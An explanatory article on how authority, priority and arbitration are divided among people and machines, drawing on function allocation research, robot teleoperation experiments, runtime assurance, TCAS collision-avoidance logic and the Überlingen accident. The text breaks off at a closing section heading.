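# Priority and arbitration rules between cooperating AI agents in human-machine systems

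## What a decision point is and why cooperating agents need rules

Priority and arbitration rules determine which person or machine makes a decision when several could make it. Such systems are now common. A driver and a lane-keeping system control the same steering wheel, a pilot and an autopilot fly the same aircraft, and one program writes software while another repairs security flaws in the same files, with an engineer supervising both. Their actions can conflict even when they share a goal.

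### The terms

An agent is a person or machine that can choose actions, and an AI agent is always a machine. A decision point is a moment when a system must settle on one of several courses of action and more than one agent could make the choice. A thermostat that alone controls a boiler never faces a decision point, because no other agent can switch the boiler on or off. If the tenant also has a switch, every cold morning brings a decision point, because either she or the thermostat could decide whether the boiler runs.

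Authority is the right to make a given decision or control a given resource. An agent always holds it relative to another agent. For example, a junior doctor may have authority over a nurse, but not over the consultant, about the dose of a drug. Authority can also be divided into narrower rights, such as the right to act without asking and the right to stop somebody else. Arbitration is a procedure, such as a vote or a coin toss, that turns conflicting claims or commands into one outcome.

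"Priority" can mean two different things. It can mean the order in which a system serves competing claims to decide, as when an ambulance and a car need the same piece of road at a junction and the ambulance goes first. It can also mean the order in which a system handles decisions that are waiting for attention, which may be needed even when nobody is in dispute. For example, an emergency department with more patients than doctors sees a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained ankle.

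Importance is how much the outcome of a decision matters. Someone allotting attention needs a narrower definition, which is how much a better decider would improve the outcome. Whether to evacuate a burning building matters a great deal, but if the automatic alarm and the fire officer would both order it, waiting for the officer gains nothing. Urgency is how quickly the consequences worsen while a decision is left unmade. Choosing a pension is important but seldom urgent, while answering a ringing telephone is often urgent but unimportant.

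### A software release and three questions

Suppose a company is preparing to release a new version of its software. A coding agent, built on a language model, has finished the new features and proposes to publish. A security agent checks the code and its outside libraries for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and a documentation agent writes the customer instructions. One on-call engineer, the operator, supervises all three. They are all working toward the same release, but the coding agent may recommend publishing tonight while the security agent recommends waiting. At the same time, the documentation agent may report that the instructions no longer match the product, and the engineer may be busy with a failure elsewhere.

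The company needs a rule for who may decide. It could let the coding agent publish without asking, reserve that step for the engineer, or let the agent publish only when the expected gain passes some threshold. It also needs a rule for whose view prevails when two agents may both decide and disagree, as the coding agent and the security agent do here. Finally, it needs a rule for which decision comes first when the engineer opens her laptop to a request to publish, a security warning and a query about wording.

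A rule that answers one of the three questions can leave the others open. The usual rule, that the human has the last word, settles whose view prevails when the engineer disagrees with a machine. It doesn't settle whether the coding agent may publish while she is asleep, how two AI agents resolve a dispute that never reaches her, or how she should choose among the messages on her screen. It makes that last choice harder, because every agent now has a reason to send its disputes to the one person who can end them. Conversely, a company could sort the engineer's queue perfectly and still have no procedure for when she and the security agent act on the release at the same moment.

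### Why agents with a common goal still conflict

One might suppose that cooperating agents clash only when somebody has programmed them badly. The release gives several reasons to doubt it.

The agents may have different information. The security agent has read a notice published this morning about a flaw in a library that the release uses, but the coding agent has not. Both recommendations are sound given the information each agent has.

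Each agent may also pursue only part of the common goal. The company built the coding agent to deliver working features and the documentation agent to keep the instructions accurate. It built no agent to deliver a good release overall, partly because nobody could define that objective precisely enough to measure it. So the two agents can have the same facts and still disagree about whether a misleading help page justifies delaying the release.

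Plans also go out of date. Suppose the documentation agent started from a plan in which a command kept its old name, and the coding agent later renamed the command for a good reason. Each agent has followed the latest plan it had, but the customer gets instructions for a command that no longer exists.

The last source of conflict is a resource that only one agent can use at a time. If there is only one test environment, the coding agent cannot try out its new feature there while the security agent runs a simulated attack. They would have this conflict even if they agreed on every fact and value. The engineer's attention is also limited in this way, and is usually scarcer than the test environment.

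If the agents could communicate fully and instantly, they would not have different information or outdated plans. But messages take time to send and process, and a decision may be due before the exchange is over. Where the agents pursue partial objectives, communication helps only if someone has already decided how much delay to accept to avoid a misleading page. It can also make things worse, because an agent that serves one part of the goal may do better on that part by overstating its case. A shared goal therefore reduces the number of conflicts, but the agents still need a way to resolve them.

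Calling the group a team does not settle much either. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 53 papers reporting experiments on human-AI teams. The fullest definition they found requires a common goal, complementary capabilities, and roles that adapt during the work. Researchers had applied the label to a person and an AI checking faces at the entrance to a restricted building, and to two people and an AI taking aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli sorted the studies into five main types and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another.

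Two of the characteristics they used bear directly on decision points. One is leadership. A manager outside the team may lead it, or one designated member, or the members in turn, or several members at once. Who may decide differs between these arrangements, but all four are compatible with a common goal. The other characteristic is interdependence. In what psychologists of teamwork call pooled work, members contribute separately and never interact, so decision points should be few and mostly about shared resources. In sequential work, one member must finish before the next can start. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members at a time. In intensive work, all members act jointly, so almost any step could belong to more than one of them. The release is planned as sequential work but becomes intensive on the evening when the warning arrives.

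### Dividing the work in advance

For a long time engineers tried to avoid such disputes by assigning every task beforehand. Research on the subject began with air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists set out a research programme for the planners of the American system, and one chapter took up the division of responsibility between "men and machines". The chapter's answer became known as Fitts's list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which in paraphrase are these:

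| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
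| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who took the list literally would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to the operator. But Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and they named training, cost and the upkeep of human skills as further considerations. Their warning was justified, because computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can, so at least part of one entry now belongs in the other column. Even so, the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions, according to a 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite.

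The list assigns each function entirely to the person or the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) instead describes ten levels of automation, from full human control to full machine control. The report covers remotely operated undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, where the operator supervised a computer that could do part of the work alone. At the lowest level, the person does everything before handing the job to the computer to carry out. At higher levels, the computer first offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person stops it in time, and then acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone.

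The scale distinguishes between ways of handling the release that could both be called "automated". One coding agent might prepare the release and wait for the engineer's approval, while another might publish it unless she objects. If she is asleep, only the second agent publishes. But the scale describes one person and one computer, so it doesn't cover how to resolve a disagreement between the coding agent and the security agent, or the order in which the engineer takes up her decisions.

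A single level of automation for a whole task was also too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguished gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer could pick a different level for each. The security agent might then scan every library by itself, while the engineer decides whether to hold the release.

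### Why a fixed division proved too rigid

The simplest objection is that many tasks do not belong to either column. William Rouse, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, asked in 1994 why designers should give a function strictly to one performer when often either the person or the computer could do it acceptably. The better choice may then depend on who is free, which the designer cannot know beforehand. Hancock and Scallen objected more generally in 1996 that designers never know enough about future situations to describe every task in the list's terms and assign it accordingly.

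Another objection would hold even if the designer could foresee everything. The list treats the person's abilities as fixed while the machine takes over some of the work, but Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing part of it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described how this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate the normal running of the process and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which may enlarge the problems with the human operator that they meant to remove. The operator now spends most of the day watching, gets little practice at the job, and has to take over when it is hardest. The foreword to the 1951 report already mentions the view that people make extremely poor monitors of machines and the suggestion that machines might do the monitoring, but it leaves the matter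 for experiments to settle.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list against most of its critics. They treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions end up with machines, and they think it captures the main pattern, which is that people automate what machines do better. The more detailed models that came later tend to cover narrow cases, and researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. One such model timed the messages shown to a car driver by estimating workload from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road. De Winter and Dodou doubt that its calculations would hold in real traffic. This is a fair defence of the list as a theory, but it does not justify using the fixed division to run a system. Machines' skill at writing code may explain why the company has a coding agent, but it does not settle whether the agent may publish despite a security warning.

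### Shared control, mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy

Designers responded by letting the division of work vary during the work, and they did so in several ways.

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same control at the same time. In a car with lane keeping, for example, the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel, and the car follows their combined effect. Traded control, by contrast, means that one party hands a task over completely to the other for a while.

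Mixed initiative means that either the person or the machine may start an action or ask a question. The term came into wider use during a public argument over whether software agents should take care of everything or interfaces should leave the user in charge. Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, describes a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. This description keeps Fitts's comparison and adds the question of when each party should act. Hearst's example is AIDE, a program that helps a user explore a data set. It suggests what to examine next and also takes direction from the user.

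In adjustable autonomy, the right to decide moves between agents during the work. For example, the coding agent might be allowed to publish small corrections by itself until the security agent issues a warning, after which the engineer decides.

Flexibility alone does not make any of these arrangements better than a fixed division. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment on a simulated control task in which people and a computer worked at various levels of automation. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Moving a decision from one agent to another also creates extra work. An operator who takes back control of a remote arm in mid-movement may find that its position no longer matches that of her control handle, and she has to align the two before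 she can do anything useful. Similarly, the engineer who takes over a half-published release, when some customers already have the new version, has to find out how far the coding agent has got before she can decide whether to stop.

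## What it means to hold authority over a decision

When the engineer takes over a half-published release, the coding agent may have to wait until she finishes, may be free to resume as soon as she pauses, or may have lost the right to publish altogether. Saying that she is "in charge" does not distinguish these cases. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) defines authority precisely enough to separate them. The paper is about robots that a person supervises from a distance, but its definition fits any two agents and anything that both of them could control.

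### Access, preemption and guarantee

Mercier and colleagues call the thing under control a resource. It can be physical, such as a steering wheel or a battery, or abstract, such as a task, a goal or a piece of information. The authority of an agent X over a resource R, relative to another agent Y, depends on three rights. Access lets X use R to reach a goal. Preemption lets X take R as soon as X needs it, even if Y is using it. A guarantee means that Y cannot take R away once X controls it.

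The coding agent and the security agent share a single test environment. If the security agent has access, it may run its simulated attack there. If it also has the right to preempt, it may stop the coding agent's test to do so. If it has a guarantee as well, the coding agent cannot interrupt the attack.

A designer cannot grant the guarantee separately from the other rights, because X has it exactly when Y lacks the right to preempt. Authority is always relative to another agent, so each pair of agents needs its own relation. If all four members of the release team could use the environment, there would be six pairs.

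### Four relations between two agents

The rights combine into four relations. Exchanging X and Y in the first two in the table gives two more, for a total of six.

| X's authority / Y's authority | X's position | Y's position | If both want the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access / preemption | May never use it | May take it at any time and keep it | Y has it |
| Access / preemption | May use it while it is free, and may lose it | May take it at any time and keep it | Y has it, and X waits |
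| Preemption / preemption | May take it at any time, and may lose it | The same as X | Control can change hands without end |
| Access / access | May use it while it is free, and keeps it until finished | The same as X | Whoever has it keeps it, and the other waits |

Mercier and colleagues describe access, preemption and guarantee as successive grades of control. The last row of the table doesn't quite fit that description, because each agent has a guarantee but no right to preempt. Neither can interrupt the other, so the agent that arrives second has to wait. Mercier and colleagues call this a context of cooperation.

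They call mutual preemption a context of competition, and regard it as inefficient or even dangerous. Suppose a test takes an hour, and the coding agent and the security agent can each take the environment back after ten minutes. Both will be busy all day, acting within their rights, without completing a test.

In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) count every relation except mutual access as a potential conflict. They seem to underestimate the problems with mutual access. If the coding agent is using the test environment and needs a file that the security agent has locked, while the security agent needs the environment before it can release the file, both wait forever because neither may take anything from the other. Even without a deadlock, an agent with an urgent job may have to wait for one with a trivial job, because mutual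 access prevents interruptions that would sometimes help the team.

### Mapping what a plan depends on

To find a conflict, a machine needs a record of who is using what, and why. Mercier and colleagues use a resource graph, a diagram whose points are resources and whose arrows mean "A needs B". Software derives the graph from the robot's plan by matching what each step requires with what other steps produce. In their example, a robot's goal is to reach a certain place. The goal needs a navigation task, which needs energy, a known position, the steering wheel and a safe distance from obstacles. If any of these is lost, the graph shows which tasks and goals are affected.

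Each resource in the graph has a state, such as present or absent, free or in use. Mercier and colleagues represent these states with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. They use the same net for every resource, so a designer can identify the undesirable states once and then check every resource for them.

These undesirable states are of two kinds. In a destruction conflict, a resource disappears while a task still depends on it, perhaps because a component has broken or an earlier task has failed. In a preemption conflict, two agents use a resource that only one can use at a time. The security warning about the release is a destruction conflict, because the plan needed a safe library and no longer has one. It would be a preemption conflict if the engineer and the coding agent were both editing the published version.

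### Repairing a conflict

When a part of the robot's software called the authority controller detects one of these states, it has the planner look for a new plan that keeps all the existing goals and everyone's authority unchanged. The new plan may include sending the operator a message. If the planner finds no such plan, it may change the authority relations, either over the disputed resource or over another resource that would help. If that fails too, it has to drop one or more goals.

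Mercier and colleagues work through a case in which the operator unexpectedly moves her joystick while the robot is driving to its destination. Both are now using the steering, which is a preemption conflict. The robot has access to the steering, but the operator has the right to preempt, so her command takes priority. This doesn't change anyone's authority, but it makes the robot's old plan impossible. The planner then searches for a plan that reaches both the robot's destination and the operator's, even though only she knows hers.

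Then she drives too close to an obstacle. This destroys the safe distance the plan depends on, and one solution is to give the steering back to the robot urgently. The controller first gives the robot the right to preempt, then takes that right from the operator. For a moment both have it, which is the competitive relation in the table. The opposite order would pass through mutual access, and the robot would have to wait for the operator to let go of the joystick while the obstacle came closer. Once the robot has the steering, it makes an emergency manoeuvre to restore the safe distance.

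The same procedure would suit the release. When the warning arrives, the planner might replace the faulty library with an older, safe version, which needs no change of authority. If the old version won't work, the planner might give the security agent temporary authority over the coding agent's files so it can write a repair. If there is no time for a repair, the company gives up the goal of publishing tonight.

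The order of these steps is open to question. Trying a new plan first makes sense, since a change of authority can confuse everybody involved. But the planner drops a goal, however minor, only after it has tried changing authority. A robot that followed the procedure literally would take the steering from its operator before abandoning a small errand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the goal matters, which the procedure does not measure.

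### An experiment with a robot and its operator

Mercier and colleagues also tested what people do in such a conflict. At an aerospace school in Toulouse, fourteen operators took turns controlling a ground robot remotely. Each had to steer it by hand to identify a target. During this task, an experimenter secretly triggered a low-battery alarm, and the robot began to drive back to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the driving-mode label blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and another display announced the return to base.

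Ten of the fourteen persisted with the target, and none of the ten understood what was happening. For nine of them the conflict lasted the full 50 seconds. The other four of the fourteen took between 6 and 35 seconds to understand. An eye tracker showed that all four had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other two signals. Three of the ten who persisted had looked at none of the signals. Two others had seen both the change of mode and the return to base but never looked at the battery, so they had evidence that the robot was leaving but not of the reason.

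The robot did not account for the conflict either, and kept attempting to return home. Tessier and Dehais classify the situation as mutual preemption over the robot's navigation. Moving the joystick gave the operator control until she released it, and then the robot's return procedure took over again.

In a second experiment, Mercier and colleagues had the controller try to change the operator's behaviour instead of the robot's. It removed the video image that operators tended to stare at and displayed a message for four seconds saying that the battery was failing and the robot was returning to base. Ten of the twelve participants gave up control at once. The other two kept it for 26 and 50 seconds. Both said they had understood the conflict but wanted to stay near the targets and thought the battery would last long enough.

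These two should be counted separately. The message corrected the others' inattention, but these two estimated the remaining power differently and perhaps also valued the target differently. More information about the robot's intentions might not have changed their minds. Their authority never changed, and the message affected only whether people chose to use it.

The groups were small and separate, so no participant was tested both with and without the message. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) reports a stronger comparison, with 23 participants assigned at random. Eight of the 12 who received no special message persisted, compared with one of the 11 who received it. If the message made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. The one who persisted despite the message had again noticed the failure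 and judged that enough power remained. The experimenters had told all the participants beforehand to let the robot return at once if the battery ran low, and had trained each of them once on that case, so persisting was an error under the rules of the task.

Even so, the experiment does not show which part of the treatment worked. The treated group lost the video picture for one second, read an explanation for three more, and then saw the picture return with the explanation over it for another three. The robot also stood still throughout. Dehais and colleagues argue that people in this state cannot disengage their attention, so removing the picture matters more than adding another alarm. But they had no group that received the same explanation without losing the picture, and a plain message in the middle of the screen might have worked nearly as well.

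Measurements from another group support the idea that attention had narrowed. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, report that nine of 13 operators persisted, and that none of the nine looked at the battery display during the failure. They spent about 95 per cent of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82 per cent for the other four. Their heart rates averaged about 17 beats a minute above resting, compared with about three for the others. It is hard to tell whether stress narrowed their attention or the robot's failure to follow commands caused the stress. The same laboratory used the same robot and scenario throughout, and some participants may appear in more than one publication, so these counts are not independent confirmations.

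### When control moves and only one side knows

Clear authority would not have prevented all such trouble. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais describe a July 2011 incident with a small unmanned helicopter. A safety pilot could take control at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, so in the table's terms he always had the right to preempt and the software did not. But the software received no signal from the switch.

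The helicopter was flying to its first waypoint when rain began, and the safety pilot took over to land it. On the way down, he happened to fly over the waypoint. The software recorded the waypoint as reached and moved on to the second phase of the plan. When the rain stopped, he handed control back and the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. Everyone on the ground expected it to resume the first phase. Three pilots and about a dozen colleagues were following the flight, and none of them correctly interpreted what it was doing.

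Pizziol and colleagues call this a knowledge conflict, in which the agents have compatible goals but different information about the situation. They distinguish it from a physical conflict, where the agents compete for a resource, and a logical conflict, where their goals contradict each other. Authority over the controls determined who flew the helicopter in the rain, but it did not establish which phase of the mission came next.

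Pizziol and colleagues propose two remedies. The designer can require both agents to take part in any change of state, or can let one agent make the change and inform the other. Joint decisions keep the agents' information the same, but a safety pilot who needed the software's agreement before acting would be of little use in an emergency. If he only has to inform the software, he is free to act. However, they point out that a person who is informed of a change may miss or misread the information, and most of the operators in the robot experiment did.

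### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Some of these failures look like problems of authority but are problems of ability, control or responsibility. Authority concerns what an agent may do. Ability is having the skill, information, time and equipment to do it. Control is the influence an agent actually has on events. Responsibility is the duty to see that things go well, and to answer for it if they do not.

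Ideally, an agent has authority only over what it can do, and responsibility only for what it has both the authority and the ability to affect. A driver may have full authority over the brakes but only half a second to use them. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it is wise to blame someone in that position merely because she formally had authority over every decision. Conversely, a car that detects the danger in time and can brake, but is permitted only to sound a warning, has the ability without the authority.

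Control can lapse even when an agent has both the authority and the ability to act. Mercier and colleagues describe an autopilot that disconnects itself without the crew noticing as a case in which no agent has authority any more. It seems more accurate to say that nobody has control. The pilots still have the right and the ability to fly the aircraft, but they believe the autopilot is flying it. Giving them more authority would not help, but a warning they noticed would. In the robot experiment, both sides acted as if they had control, and the difficulty was making one of them stop.

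Responsibility is probably the easiest of the four to misplace, because an organisation can assign it on paper. Suppose the coding agent publishes 200 small corrections a day, and the company makes the engineer answerable for all of them. She has the authority to stop any correction and can judge any one of them, but she doesn't have time to read all 200, so she has no real control over most of what is published in her name. If a correction causes damage, her right to stop it will look like a reason to blame her, even though she could not have checked every one.

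### Who may change the authority

When the robot's operator drove too close to the obstacle, the planner transferred the right to preempt from her to the robot. Somebody must have given the planner the power to do that and a rule for when to use it. Mercier and colleagues call the criteria for gaining and losing this right "meta-authority" and leave them to future experiments.

Tessier and Dehais compare ways of deciding who may change the division of work between an operator and a machine. If only the machine may change it, the machine can react quickly, but the operator cannot take over when she believes that it is behaving wrongly. If only the operator may change it, she can anticipate trouble, but performance suffers when she reacts late or makes a mistake, and designers often wrongly treat her as an infallible last resort. Letting either of them start a change seems best to Tessier and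 Dehais, provided that the designer tunes the arrangement well, but the operator and the machine may then disagree about the change itself. Most existing criteria for a transfer, such as a list of events that trigger it, suit only the mission they were written for.

Inagaki and Sheridan offer a more general way to compare the options. They consider a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead has braked sharply and that the driver has not reacted. The computer may either warn her or brake by itself. Its two judgements, about the traffic and about the driver, can each be wrong, and Inagaki and Sheridan assume that they fail independently. The chance of preventing an accident is then:

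With a warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

With automatic braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

Suppose the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 98 per cent of drivers' failures to react, and that drivers respond in time to 80 per cent of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents about 93 per cent of the accidents, and a warning about 74 per cent. Braking is always at least as effective as warning, because a warning works only if the driver responds in time. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine must sometimes be able to take authority without human permission. They recognise that this conflicts with the principle that the human is always in command, and with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

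The formulas alone do not justify a takeover, however, because false alarms also matter. Suppose that in 10,000 moments when the driver is not braking, only 10 are dangerous, and that the computer mistakes 2 per cent of the safe ones for dangerous. Automatic braking would prevent about nine accidents, and warnings would prevent about seven, but either system would also react wrongly about 200 times. A needless warning is annoying, but needless emergency braking can cause a collision from behind, as Inagaki and Sheridan note. A criterion for taking authority therefore has to include how often danger occurs and how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how good the machine's judgement is.

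What the machine takes over also matters. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is coming up behind. The computer can ignore her steering for a while, which guarantees that she can't change lanes during that time, or it can stiffen the wheel, which she can overcome by pushing harder. In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and two other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to let the computer block a lane change, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that forbids what they want to do. The stiffer wheel is a compromise, but it prevents fewer accidents because drivers can override it when they are wrong.

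Even with an agreed criterion, somebody has to apply it. If the engineer and the security agent may both reassign the right to publish the release, and each may reverse the other's decision, they are back in mutual preemption, now over the authority to publish instead of the release itself. A further rule about who may reassign that authority would also need somebody to apply it. At some level, the company has to set an authority relation that none of the agents can change while they are working.

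## Fixed orders of priority in aircraft, vehicles and robots

The simplest authority relation to set in advance is a ranking. The designer puts the claimants in order, and when several of them could decide, the highest one with an applicable claim does so. If the designer numbers the agents from 1 at the top, the rule is:

Decider = the agent with the lowest number whose claim applies in the present situation

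For the software release, the company might rank the engineer first, the security agent second and the coding agent third. The engineer decides if she has given an order about the release. If she hasn't, perhaps because she is asleep, the security agent delays the release when there is a serious flaw that nobody has repaired. If there is no such flaw, the coding agent may publish the new version once it has passed its tests.

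The conditions for a claim matter at least as much as the order of priority. If the security agent's claim applied whenever it had any doubt about a library, the coding agent would never publish anything, even though the agents' ranks would be the same. The designer also needs a default for when no claim applies, such as leaving the current version in place. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, the higher agent has the right to preempt and the lower one has only access.

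Developers rank the text instructions given to language models in a similar way, but such rules have a longer record in machines that move.

### Layers in a mobile robot

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built a robot's entire control system this way, dividing the software into layers by behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. He planned five more layers, up to reasoning about how objects behave. He tested each layer thoroughly and left it unchanged while he added the next. Other designers usually arranged the software as a chain, from sensing through mapping and planning to the motors, and every link had to work before the robot could run.

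Each layer consists of small modules that exchange messages over wires. A higher layer can suppress a lower module's input, replacing the usual messages with its own, or inhibit an output, blocking the messages on that wire. Both effects last for a fixed time. The lower layer keeps running throughout, and its commands get through again once the higher layer stops sending and the suppression runs out.

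Priority is therefore assigned to individual wires rather than whole layers. In the lowest layer, one module steers the robot away from nearby obstacles and another stops it when something is straight ahead. The wandering layer replaces the steering command with one that accounts for both the obstacles and the desired direction, but it does not override the emergency stop. If the designer ranked the whole wandering layer above the lowest layer, the robot would drive into things.

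The robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. With the exploring layer added, it went around people and still reached its goal. Sometimes a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, and the robot stood still because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out. A separate module then detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started looking for a new goal. Brooks had completed only the two lowest layers and part of the third, so his results provide little evidence about whether all eight would work together.

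He also recognised that a goal's importance depends on context. A robot inspecting a railway track should abandon the inspection when a train approaches, but it still has to keep its balance while it gets off the track. Fixed wiring can handle this only if the designer has thought of the train and built a module that detects it.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a simpler controller take over from a more sophisticated one, the reverse of the order in Brooks's robot. Engineers use it when the main controller performs well but they cannot prove that it is safe, perhaps because it learned its behaviour from data. They add a backup controller that is simple enough to verify, and a monitor that chooses between the two. The backup has priority only when further delay might make recovery impossible.

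A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor makes a check at regular intervals, using this rule:

Switch to the backup if the main controller could take the system out of the recoverable states before the next check

Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and the backup can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is 2 metres. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The backup therefore has to take over once the wall is less than 2.2 metres away. If the monitor waited until the distance was 1 metre, the backup would take over too late to prevent a collision.

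The guarantee holds only if the designer's assumptions are correct. On a wet floor the robot might brake half as hard and need 4 metres to stop. The designer could assume that the floor is always wet, but then the backup would take over almost twice as far from every obstacle, even when the floor is dry. Control might also switch back and forth, because the main controller could speed the robot up again as soon as the backup had slowed it down. To prevent this, designers can require a larger safety margin for handing control back than for taking it.

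### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II, which works independently of air traffic control. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes its logic in a booklet on version 7.1. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with the aircraft's altitude. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. For example, two aircraft 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 60 seconds left. The unit first issues a traffic advisory so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

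Two aircraft that both have TCAS II need to move in opposite directions. Their units exchange messages once a second and follow these steps:

1. Before choosing a direction, each unit checks whether the other has already sent its choice.
2. If it has, the unit chooses the opposite direction.
3. If it has not, the unit chooses from the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and sends a message restricting the other to the opposite direction.
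4. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The address is an identifying number. Suppose both units select a climb, and the addresses are 4,200,000 and 9,700,000. The second aircraft then changes to a descent. (Later versions also allow a reversal if the situation changes after the first advisory.)

An address tells nobody which aircraft would be better at descending, but the tie-break does not need that information. The possible outcomes are:

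| | Second aircraft climbs | Second aircraft descends |
|---|---|---|
| **First aircraft climbs** | Danger | Safe |
| **First aircraft descends** | Safe | Danger |

Either aircraft can safely climb while the other descends, so the units only have to agree on which does which. If each unit chose at random, both would choose the same direction half the time. Comparing addresses avoids this as long as the rule is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Manufacturers achieve the practical equivalent by building the same rule into every unit. The rule does not have to be clever or fair, because neither aircraft loses anything by being the one to descend.

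A fixed priority rule fails if one side lacks a fact that the rule depends on. A newer standard listed by GlobalSpec distinguishes "senior" and "junior" systems. It does not allow a junior system to use an older transponder that cannot transmit its rank, because the coordination rules would fail.

Arbitrary tie-breaks suit only decisions where any agreed outcome will do. If the coding agent and the security agent both start to edit a file, alphabetical order is a good way to decide which goes first, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to publish software with a security flaw.

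Safety studies summarised by the FAA found that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even counting the few it would cause. But safe separation also depends on pilots responding as the system's designers expected.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, and both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the same man in Zurich. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

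| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot is already starting to descend, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, who has had no reply, repeats his instruction |
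| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second message ended the discussion and seemed to confirm the instructor's choice. The controller also said the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was ahead and to the left.

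The crew's documents did not make clear whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in collision avoidance, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A table in the flight manual called the order to climb a "recommendation to the crew". The BFU found that international and national rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the systemic causes. It also blamed the management in Zurich, which had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while his colleague rested. On the night of the accident, the controller on duty was moving between two workstations, with the main telephone lines down and the visual conflict alert switched off for technical work.

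To avoid the collision, both crews needed to rank TCAS above the controller. Sharing just any ranking would not have been enough, as it would be for a tie-break. If both crews had ranked the controller first and TCAS second, both aircraft would have descended. The Tupolev would have followed the controller's order to descend, and the Boeing, which had no order from the controller to change altitude, would have followed the TCAS order to descend. If both crews had ranked TCAS first, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

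TCAS should take priority over the controller in an emergency because it coordinates both aircraft, even though its advisories are not always better than the controller's instructions. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But he was directing one aircraft without knowing which advisory TCAS had given the other. The advisories were not sent to his screen automatically, and he missed the radio report while dealing with a third aircraft.

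### Later rules and the successor to TCAS

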